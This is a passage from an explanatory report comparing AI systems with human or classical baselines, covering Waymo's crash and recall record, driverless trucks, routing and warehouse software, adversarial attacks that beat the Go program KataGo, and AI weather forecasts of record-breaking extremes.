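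The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. But it had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. In most rear-end crashes, another vehicle hits the driverless car from behind, which the driverless car can do little to prevent. Jang, who studied all operators, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front.

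Insurance claims provide separate evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) and Waymo's own pages both describe a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. The paper reports 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Old cars without safety technology therefore explain very little of Waymo's advantage, although they explain much of Tesla's.

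Waymo cannot exclude drunk and distracted drivers from its benchmark, because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The size of the reduction gives some reassurance, because a group of careful drivers would need less than a fifth of the average injury-crash rate to match it, including crashes that other people cause. Some drivers may be that safe, but there is no way to identify them from the data.

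### An independent check

The best outside study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which the IIHS funded. The researchers read company reports of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or possibly for 22% of the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The analysis was independent, but it relied on subjective judgements and on crash descriptions and mileage from Waymo.

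The study also provides a check on Waymo's human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported crashes, but dividing their human injury rates by 0.68 makes them comparable to Waymo's. All rates in the table are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | Human rate: Waymo's benchmark | Human rate: Teoh and colleagues, corrected | Reduction on Waymo's benchmark | Reduction on the other |
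|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.96 | 71% | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 65% | 66% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.09 | 84% | 75% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.87 | 90% | 64% |

The benchmarks agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's method gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive. Closer matching is better in principle, and the wider area probably makes human drivers look safer than they are in central San Francisco. But the 90% figure depends heavily on Waymo's weighting. The reduction is about two-thirds or more with either benchmark, though the human data cover different years.

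Empty cars make the injury figures look better, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to hurt. Jang compared how often the more serious driverless and human crashes injured someone, and found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. Empty cars can't explain why there were fewer crashes. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes.

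Waymo's safety record does not carry over to other companies. In early data from San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less per mile than human ride-hail drivers, but Cruise's crashed significantly more. Cruise took its cars off the road in 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

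### Why injuries are easier to judge than deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles is a small sample. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers' involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on the roads they studied, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. (A fatal collision between two cars counts twice, once for each driver.) At that rate, Waymo's mileage would produce

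2.2 × 2.71 ≈ 6 involvements.

If the cars were as dangerous as the average driver, the number of fatal crashes would vary around six by chance. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, gives a 1.7% probability of at most one fatal crash and a 6.2% probability of at most two. By the usual 5% standard, Waymo could therefore claim an improvement only if its cars had been in at most one.

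If the cars really do halve the risk, the expected number of fatal crashes is three. Confirming the halving would take one or none, and the chance of that is only 20%. Twice the mileage, which Waymo should reach in late 2027 at its present pace, would raise the chance of confirming it to about 60%.

Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, compared with an expected number of about 1,020, which chance would typically move by about 32 either way. The difference in serious injuries, three against an expected 58, is also far beyond chance. Deaths are probably fewer too, since violent crashes cause both, but Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes and says that it has not driven far enough to test one. It had a similar problem earlier, when *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) described 6.1 million miles as enough to detect only moderate to large differences in the rates of low-severity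 events.

### Closed lanes and hand signals in 2026

All these comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo began offering rides in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo suspended freeway rides and recalled thousands of cars, some of which had driven past signs closing the ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported that the cars were ready to return to freeways at the end of July after a software update.

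Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes after the update, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

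On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month the only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November. NHTSA is also examining why the cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after an update that was supposed to prevent it. A separate investigation concerns a car that struck a nine-year-old near a school in January, causing minor injuries.

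Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven closed-lane incidents, so they would not have raised its crash rate even if the analysis had included freeways. A hazard appears in a crash rate only after a collision, which makes crash rates a poor way to detect danger to road workers. The incidents are good evidence of a recurring fault. However, their rate cannot be calculated without a mileage figure, and people sometimes drive into work zones too, so the incidents cannot show whether Waymo's freeway driving is more dangerous than a person's.

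The faults involved closed ramps, hand signals and school buses, which all require a driver to notice that the usual rules have changed. Broad knowledge should help driving most in these situations. Remote staff may not help much, because nothing prompts a car to request help when it misidentifies a closed lane as open. Since the fleet shares its software, thousands of cars can have the same weakness, although a successful update can also repair them all.

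### Driverless trucks

Driverless trucks have a much shorter record than driverless cars. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, though the software kept driving. By October 2025 Aurora had added a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso and reported 100,000 driverless miles with no collisions caused by its system. Its rival Kodiak started on private roads in the oilfields of west Texas. Waymo gave up its trucking programme in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

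Long-distance trucks repeat a few routes and meet hardly any pedestrians, which seems to make freight an easier domain than city driving. But a loaded truck can weigh 36 tonnes and needs a long distance to stop, and a freight company cannot simply avoid freeways when construction crews close a lane.

A crash-free record over 100,000 miles is very weak evidence of safety. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers on city streets had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have a 67% chance of covering 100,000 miles without one. The chance would be higher on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Even a million miles would provide little evidence about serious injuries. At Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about an 81% chance of having none over that distance.

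A fair test would compare driverless trucks with human-driven heavy trucks on the same highways. The Waymo studies are no substitute, because they exclude freeways and mostly cover passenger cars. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for other companies without their mileage, and they want the government to require every operator to publish its mileage by month and location. Until truck operators have driven enough miles and have a matching benchmark, nobody can say whether their trucks are safer than human-driven ones.

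### How fast the boundary has moved

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, but the public service didn't open until 2020, in Phoenix. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Expansion then became much faster. In September 2026 Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it added nearly 250 square miles in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its cars had covered 220 million miles by the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), so they drove about 50 million in the following three months. That is roughly as many as in the four years that Teoh and colleagues studied.

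The prediction that driverless cars would improve slowly, one place at a time, therefore fits the years up to 2024 better than the years since. Once a system works in several cities, much of what it has learned evidently carries over to the next. New conditions have been harder to handle than new cities. Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in only five areas before the November pause, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), and it has now had to take them off freeways twice. Its safety data also include little or no driving in snow, which its cars will have to handle to run all year in Denver.

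## Field trials and benchmark contests in routing and warehouses

In the travelling salesman problem, a planner chooses the order of one delivery van's stops. The vehicle routing problem is harder because the planner must also divide the customers among several vans of limited capacity. The goal in both is to keep the total distance or cost as low as possible.

A van with 20 stops can visit them in 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 different orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to check them all. Exact solvers avoid checking every order by proving that whole groups of routes are too long to be worth examining. In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) used the exact solver Concorde to find the quickest routes for 1,107 real Amazon vans with nearly 150 stops each, which took an average of 142 seconds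 per van.

### How classical and learned solvers work

Firms often need an answer sooner than that, or have problems too large for an exact solver. They then use methods from operations research (the mathematical study of planning and logistics) that find very good routes without proving they are the best.

A typical program first builds a rough route, for example by always going to the nearest unvisited stop. It then looks for small changes that shorten the route. Suppose four stops lie at the corners of a 4 km by 3 km rectangle, and the route follows both 5 km diagonals and both 3 km sides, for a total of 16 km. Replacing the diagonals with the two 4 km sides cuts it to 14 km. The mathematician Merrill Flood published this kind of swap in 1956, and later programs exchange three or more links at once.

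Eventually no small change improves the route, even though a very different route may be shorter. To escape this local optimum, the program makes a random change, or "kick", improves the result again and keeps it only if it beats the old route. LKH-3, a leading solver, relies on such swaps and kicks. HGS keeps a population of plans, combines parts of two and improves the result with swaps. AILS-II works mainly on one plan, which it repeatedly disturbs and repairs. Experts wrote the rules for all three, and none of the programs learns from past problems.

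A learned solver replaces some or all of those rules with a neural network. Developers train it on many practice problems, either by having it copy a classical solver's routes or by rewarding it for shorter routes. The usual design takes the van's position and the remaining stops as input, gives each stop a probability, adds the most likely one to the route and repeats. Training is slow, but the finished network can plan a route in a fraction of a second.

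### Benchmark results

*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of program on public benchmark problems. The table shows each program's average computing time and how much longer its plans were than the best known plans. Among the neural solvers, GFACS was the most accurate on the smaller problems, and ReLD was the most accurate of the fast ones.

| Program | Type | Under 1,000 customers (99 problems) | 1,000 to 10,000 customers (5 problems) |
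|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest stop first | Simple rule | 21.2%, 0.03 seconds | 15.2%, 1 second |
| HGS | Classical | 0.3%, 111 seconds | 3.6%, 24 minutes |
| AILS-II | Classical | 0.6%, 134 seconds | 1.6%, 23 minutes |
| ReLD | Neural | 4.1%, 0.4 seconds | 10.2%, 5 seconds |
| GFACS | Neural with classical local search | 2.6%, 406 seconds | 7.7%, 4 hours (solved 4 of 5) |

Much of GFACS's accuracy comes from its classical part. When Ba and colleagues switched off local search in the final round, the solver's gap on the smaller problems rose from 2.6% to 36.8%. Several other neural solvers did worse than the nearest-stop rule on some groups of problems. For single vans with fewer than 1,000 stops, LKH-3 essentially matched the best known routes in 8 seconds, while the best neural solver took nearly 13 minutes to come within 0.1% of them.

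The test was hard for the neural solvers because their developers had trained them on evenly scattered customers, whereas the benchmarks include clusters and other irregular patterns, and Ba and colleagues allowed no extra training. *Neural Deconstruction Search for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Hottung, Wong-Chung and Tierney, 2025) reports a learned method that matches or surpasses leading classical solvers on three kinds of routing problem. A neural network removes customers from a plan and a simple rule puts them back, so this method is also a hybrid. Ba and colleagues object that many such wins came against weak classical programs or in settings that handicapped those programs.

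Speed is the clearest advantage of neural solvers. In *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* (2026), Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues gave classical solvers ten minutes on a set of 100 problems that includes the 99 smaller ones in the table. The average gaps were 0.08% for AILS-II, 0.15% for HGS, 1.61% for LKH-3 and 3.95% for OR-Tools, Google's widely used free software. ReLD came close to the OR-Tools figure in under half a second, though on a different machine. Speed can come with a much larger loss of quality. In *Neural Cluster First, Route Second* (2026), a fast neural method needed 21 seconds in total for its 1,000-customer problems, compared with 5.3 hours for HGS, but its plans were 31% longer than LKH-3's, while those of HGS were 2% shorter.

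On small problems, no future system, however intelligent, could improve on HGS by an amount a haulier would notice. Queiroga and colleagues ran HGS for up to a minute on each of 10,000 problems with 100 customers each, for which the best solutions were known, and its plans were on average 0.003% longer than the best ones.

The best known plans for larger problems can be improved a little more. In January 2026 Queiroga and colleagues opened a 30-day contest to improve the best known plans for 100 problems with 1,000 to 10,000 customers. Teams submitted 1,932 improvements, but the largest total improvement on any problem was 0.42%. The winners, from Huawei and City University of Hong Kong, used about 117 years of processor time and held 51 of the 100 records at the end. They and the third-placed team used large language models to rewrite parts of AILS-II, keeping the versions that worked best.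 Because so much computing power was involved, it is impossible to tell from the result how much the language models contributed.

*VRPAgent* (2025) gives more direct evidence, since its language model wrote rules for a classical search that outperformed human-designed ones on several routing problems. *LLM-Driven Joint Evolution of Coupled Heuristics Components for Routing Optimization* (2026) cut the average gap on 12 benchmark problems to 1.7%, from 6.2% for an older classical method, though the best classical solvers usually achieve smaller gaps. Both finished solvers are still specialized, but a general model helped write each one. In the November 2026 entries of CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026), a public log of record plans, most contributors who named a method still named a classical one, and one credited "AI-assisted" work for six records.

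### ORION at UPS

Benchmarks measure distance on a map, while the best-known evidence from real streets concerns ORION, the program UPS uses to order the stops of 55,000 American drivers. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company built ORION and lists only classical methods, including a form of swapping that dates from 1973.

The first version failed in road tests. Its routes followed no regular pattern from day to day and ignored how loaders had arranged the van, so drivers would have lost time looking for parcels. It sent drivers to deliver to businesses late in the day, when they were supposed to be collecting from them, and its maps had errors. UPS had few written rules for what made a good route, so the team spent months building routes by hand to find out. The version that worked minimises

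travel cost + waiting cost + lateness penalty + penalty for leaving the usual order.

The last term keeps each customer near a familiar position in the sequence. The team also penalized left turns and zigzagging across busy streets, because both increase the risk of accidents.

In 2008 UPS tried ORION on every route at a centre with about 20 drivers in York, Pennsylvania, so that one route could not improve at the expense of another. Results improved only after the team corrected the data and trained the staff. UPS then tested it at two more centres, and later at eight others, before introducing it nationwide. The company put the cost at $295 million and projected annual savings of 100 million miles and $300 million to $400 million. The mileage saving is about 7 miles per driver per day, assuming 55,000 drivers who each work 250 days a year.

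These are company figures with no comparison group. UPS measured each centre before, during and after the change, and the team moved on only after the centre had sustained a target improvement for at least two weeks. Some centres may have met the target by chance, and better maps and training might have improved results even without ORION. UPS introduced the program in stages until 2016, so it could have compared centres that had it with centres still waiting, but Holland and colleagues describe no such comparison. A finance group outside the project verified the savings, which makes them more credible but doesn't show how much of them ORION caused.

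Holland and colleagues write that ORION adjusts the usual route better than drivers do on average, but that some drivers can still beat it. This modestly superhuman performance came from operations research, without a neural network.

### The Last Mile Routing Challenge

Amazon also gives its drivers computed routes, but the drivers often depart from them. In 2021 Amazon and MIT held a contest to learn from those departures. They released 6,112 past routes from 17 American depots, with the order in which the driver had made the stops. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), 229 teams entered and 48 qualified for the final. Their programs had to predict the order that good drivers had followed on 3,072 hidden routes, rather than find the quickest route.

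*Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) describes the score as the product of two measures: how far the predicted sequence departed from the driver's, and how many edits would turn one sequence into the other, weighted by the distance between the stops involved. A perfect match scored 0. The table gives results from Cook and colleagues, who won the $100,000 first prize. The winning entry's score is for the hidden routes, and the other scores are for the 1,107 routes that the team also solved exactly.

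| Route | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Quickest route | 0.070 |
| Quickest route that finishes each zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
| Winning entry | 0.025 |
| Winners' improved version, after the contest | 0.020 |
| Quick route that visits the zones in the driver's own order | 0.005 |

A zone is a small delivery area with about seven stops. Drivers usually finished one zone before entering the next, and often worked up one row of zones and back down the neighbouring row. The winners extracted these patterns from past routes and added penalties for breaking them to a classical local search. The rules allowed 12 hours for training, enough for a large neural network, but the winning program used 109 seconds. *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023) describes another team's method, which reversed some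 sequences so that the driver would reach stops with more packages earlier.

The drivers' routes took 12.9% more travel time than the quickest ones, about 3 hours 24 minutes compared with 3 hours 1 minute. Software is plainly superhuman at minimising travel time. Cook and colleagues' program came within 0.004% of the optimum after one second on a laptop.

But travel time omits much of a driver's work. Amazon said drivers departed from the "optimal" routes because they know where they can park, when traffic is bad, which roads are awkward and which stops they can conveniently serve together. The 23-minute difference comes to about 9 seconds per stop. If the driver's order saves 10 seconds of parking and walking at each stop, it is faster overall. The contest data don't show whether it does, because they contain estimated travel times but no measurements of a whole working day under both routes.

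A delivery-routing program can be superhuman at its written objective and still produce worse routes in practice, as UPS discovered with the first version of its program. This problem doesn't arise in chess, where the rules state the entire objective. Scoring routing programs on how closely their routes resemble those of good drivers accounts for considerations that the written objective omits, but it also rules out superhuman results, since a route better than the driver's would lose points.

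It is also unclear whether the programs learned to copy the drivers or Amazon's routing software. Amazon never released the routes it had proposed to the drivers, so Cook and colleagues could not separate the drivers' choices from the software's. The regular order of the zones looks more like a product of the software. A better test would assign vans at random to the solver's route or the driver's preferred one, and record hours worked, failed deliveries and injuries.

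### Robots in warehouses

Amazon has hundreds of thousands of mobile robots in its warehouses. Some drive under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a workstation. Others carry single parcels and use a small conveyor belt to unload them at the right chute. Hundreds of robots may share a floor, and they often get in each other's way.

*DeepFleet* (2025), by Amazon Robotics, presents four neural network designs for forecasting this traffic. The researchers tested how well each model predicted robots' movements over the next 60 seconds, using seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that they had kept out of training. The best model, trained on about 5 million robot-hours, predicts each robot's movements from what is nearby. Its average position error was 8.7 metres after allowing for differences in timing, and its estimate of the share of time robots lost to congestion was off by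 3.4%. A model nine times as large, which treated the floor as an image, had errors of 25 metres and 187%.

Amazon hopes to use such forecasts to reroute robots before congestion forms. The tests compared the four designs with one another and included no human baseline. They measured prediction, so they do not show that robots guided by DeepFleet would deliver orders sooner.

These robots also avoid one of the hardest jobs in the warehouse, which is picking single items off crowded shelves. Engineers standardised the shelves and marked out the floor, so a robot only has to lift, carry and tip. A picker has to spot each item among others and grip it correctly, whether it is a glass jar, a bag of rice or a loose cable. Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox implies that AI will master such work late, and skill at directing traffic is no evidence against that. A single warehouse therefore contains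 several domains, and a developer who has solved one may have made little progress on the next. Mistakes are also more serious in picking than in traffic, since a poor grip can break the goods while a poor route wastes a few seconds.

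## Experiments that test superhuman systems outside familiar conditions

A learning program is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training data. Researchers call it distribution shift when the conditions of use differ from those of training. In one mild example, neural routing solvers trained on evenly scattered customers did badly on clustered ones.

An average score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a weather model's errors are about 2 degrees, except in one case in 1,000, where they are 6. Its RMSE is √(0.999 × 2² + 0.001 × 6²), or 2.008, so the rare failures raise the score by less than half a percent. Match results can hide weaknesses too. A Go program that lost one game in 20 would still have about a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row, as AlphaGo Master did. More games would not reveal the weakness if opponents who play conventional Go never reach the positions in which the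 program goes wrong. To find these weaknesses, researchers have to look for unusual inputs, either by training a program to search for them or by selecting rare cases that occur naturally.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and learns through self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. In self-play, a program's search uses the same network to predict both players' moves. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could query that network about any position but had no access to its parameters. It started out playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

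A game of Go ends when both players pass. Wang and colleagues' first adversary learned to make KataGo pass while KataGo was still behind under the computer scoring rules, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result was open. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games, so they trained a new one, which found a more serious weakness.

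The table shows the new adversary's results against KataGo without the ban on passing. "Visits" are the positions that KataGo's search examines before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. More search reduces the weakness but is not a practical fix, because ten million visits would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

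Amateurs can beat the adversary, although KataGo would easily beat them. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points, which would place it far above every human player. Elo ratings can't describe the results among the adversary, KataGo and amateurs, because Elo assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat a weak one.

### The encirclement that KataGo misjudges

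A Go player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group where KataGo can surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. If KataGo doesn't respond in time, the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

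People can easily learn to recognise the danger, and the defence is simple to teach to a novice. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often evaluates its position as lost only one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then used the same pattern without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically any opponent. The weakness extends beyond one version of KataGo. Other people have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had trained against neither.

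### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program reliably beat the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against a version from May 2023, and the updated adversary won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

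In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two defences of their own. The table gives the results of the new attacks they trained.

| Defence | New attack | Visits for the defended program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
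| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | Ring with small groups inside, on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Training KataGo from ring positions made attacks harder but did not end them. *Beyond the Board* reports that another ring attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536. The gift attack uses no ring and relies on Go's ban on moves that recreate an earlier position. KataGo gives up two stones and needs to recapture one, but the adversary arranges the board so that the ban blocks the recapture. Training the gift attack took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

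Tseng and colleagues defended KataGo over nine rounds, alternately training an adversary to beat it and training KataGo to beat that adversary. With a modest amount of search, the final version of KataGo won nearly all its games against the earlier adversaries. An adversary that had never met the earlier versions still found the elongated ring attack, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. More search quickly weakened this attack, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The attack with the very small inner group weakened much less and still won 42% at 65,536 visits. KataGo had to learn each variant almost separately, although people find them about equally difficult.

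The last defence tested whether the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe, and that this test might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. It won two of its three games against professionals but lost 78% of its games against a retrained adversary. On their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers rate the program "just shy of superhuman" at half the search used in the adversary test, so a stronger transformer might do better. *ResTNet* (2024) combined the two kinds of network and significantly reduced the original attack's success rate from about 70%, though Tseng and colleagues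 describe the resulting program as still vulnerable.

The researchers now suspect that self-play is a cause of the weakness, because a program that plays only itself may never explore enough to learn that it misjudges rings of stones. They remain hopeful that training against a large enough collection of attacks could make a Go program safe, because defending against any one known attack takes little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

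No later published test appears to show that anyone has removed the weakness. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a head start of two stones. A Hong Kong press report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), describes the deciding game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting, which does not sound like a ring attack. Shin had five hours and KataGo 20 seconds a move. He began about 18½ points ahead and won by 11½. Shin needed two extra stones to win by playing well, whereas Pelrine could win by exploiting the weakness even after giving KataGo nine, though the versions and conditions differed.

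### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used natural extremes as their test. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 grid squares and found the record for each square s and calendar month m in the ERA5 reanalysis. For heat, this is

r(s, m) = the maximum of x(s, t) over all times t in month m, 1979–2017,

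where x is the temperature two metres above the ground. A heat record occurs in 2020 whenever x(s, t) is higher than r(s, m). Cold records use the minimum, and wind records use the maximum wind speed. The years 1979 to 2017 supplied all or nearly all of the training data for the AI models they tested, so a record is a value that those models had not seen at that place in that month.

The test year, 2020, contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With two readings a day, only about one case in 1,100 was a heat record, so even large errors on heat records would hardly affect an annual average. The records are far from independent. One heatwave can set records in hundreds of neighbouring squares. It can also set several in the same square, because Zhang and colleagues did not raise the threshold after each new record.

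One study compared three AI models from 2023 (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast from ECMWF's physics-based system. Over the whole test year, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most forecast ranges, and all three AI models predicted wind better at nearly every range. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every range, with the largest advantage in the first five days. The AI models also predicted too few records. The results for 2018 were similar.

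The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as they would if the forecasts had a ceiling. If the old record is 40 degrees, a model that never predicts more than that will be at least 1 degree too low at 41 and at least 3 too low at 43. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models behave as if they had a soft limit near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas the equations in HRES have no such limit.

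### Whether the AI models really have a ceiling

Choosing cases by their outcome can distort a comparison. A forecaster who predicted extreme heat every day would look excellent if scored only on the days when it occurred. Meteorologists call this the forecaster's dilemma. To check for it, Zhang and colleagues selected cases in which HRES and a version of GraphCast had both predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. It also did better when they counted both false alarms and missed records.

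These checks leave another problem. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and Fuxi were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median. Suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the record is 40. The mean and median are both 38, so 38 is the ideal forecast for all three models. When the temperature exceeds 40, it averages about 41.1, so the forecast is about 3.1 degrees too low. When it exceeds 42, it averages about 42.7, so the forecast is about 4.7 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin even though the forecast is ideal for the training objective. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking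 heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) both make this objection about forecasts of the average. The near-linear growth in error is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling.

But the objection doesn't explain why HRES did better. A single forecast drawn at random from the same bell curve would also average 38 on the days when records fell, so it would be too low by the same amount on average. For temperature, a more likely explanation is the choice of reference data. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the standard AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, which comes from the same system as HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid with the same reference for every model. In forecasts of ERA5's heat and cold records made two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the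 reference, but HRES had the smallest errors when the operational analysis was the reference. For wind, however, HRES predicted the strength of observed records better with either reference.

### Tests of newer models

Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they are trained on the same history. Two studies from October 2026 tested this on weather from 2022, and the expectation was mostly wrong for heat.

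Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two Google DeepMind AI models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. Depending on the forecast range, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its heat record, all the physics-based forecasts issued 12 hours earlier were too low.

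They also used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if a record is set and 0.09 if it isn't, so the score penalises both missed records and false alarms. WeatherNext 2's score for records three days ahead was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. That comparison used ECMWF's operational analysis, on which WeatherNext 2 had trained, and the results against ERA5 were mixed. Readings from 5,778 weather stations are a better check because neither AI model trained on them directly. Against those readings, WeatherNext 2 was still 10% better at three days and 19% better at three and a half.

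Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. For heat two days ahead, the AI models' scores were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's. At thresholds two standard deviations beyond the record, they were 55–62% better. These percentages overstate how well the AI models predict record heat. Only 28 cases passed the higher threshold, and about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain at the record itself came from cases in which no record occurred. On the heat records that did occur, its full forecast was 3% worse than the physics-based one, and on the 28 most extreme cases it was 18% worse. WeatherNext 2 was mostly better at not predicting records that never occurred, which is valuable but doesn't show that it can better predict the worst heatwaves.

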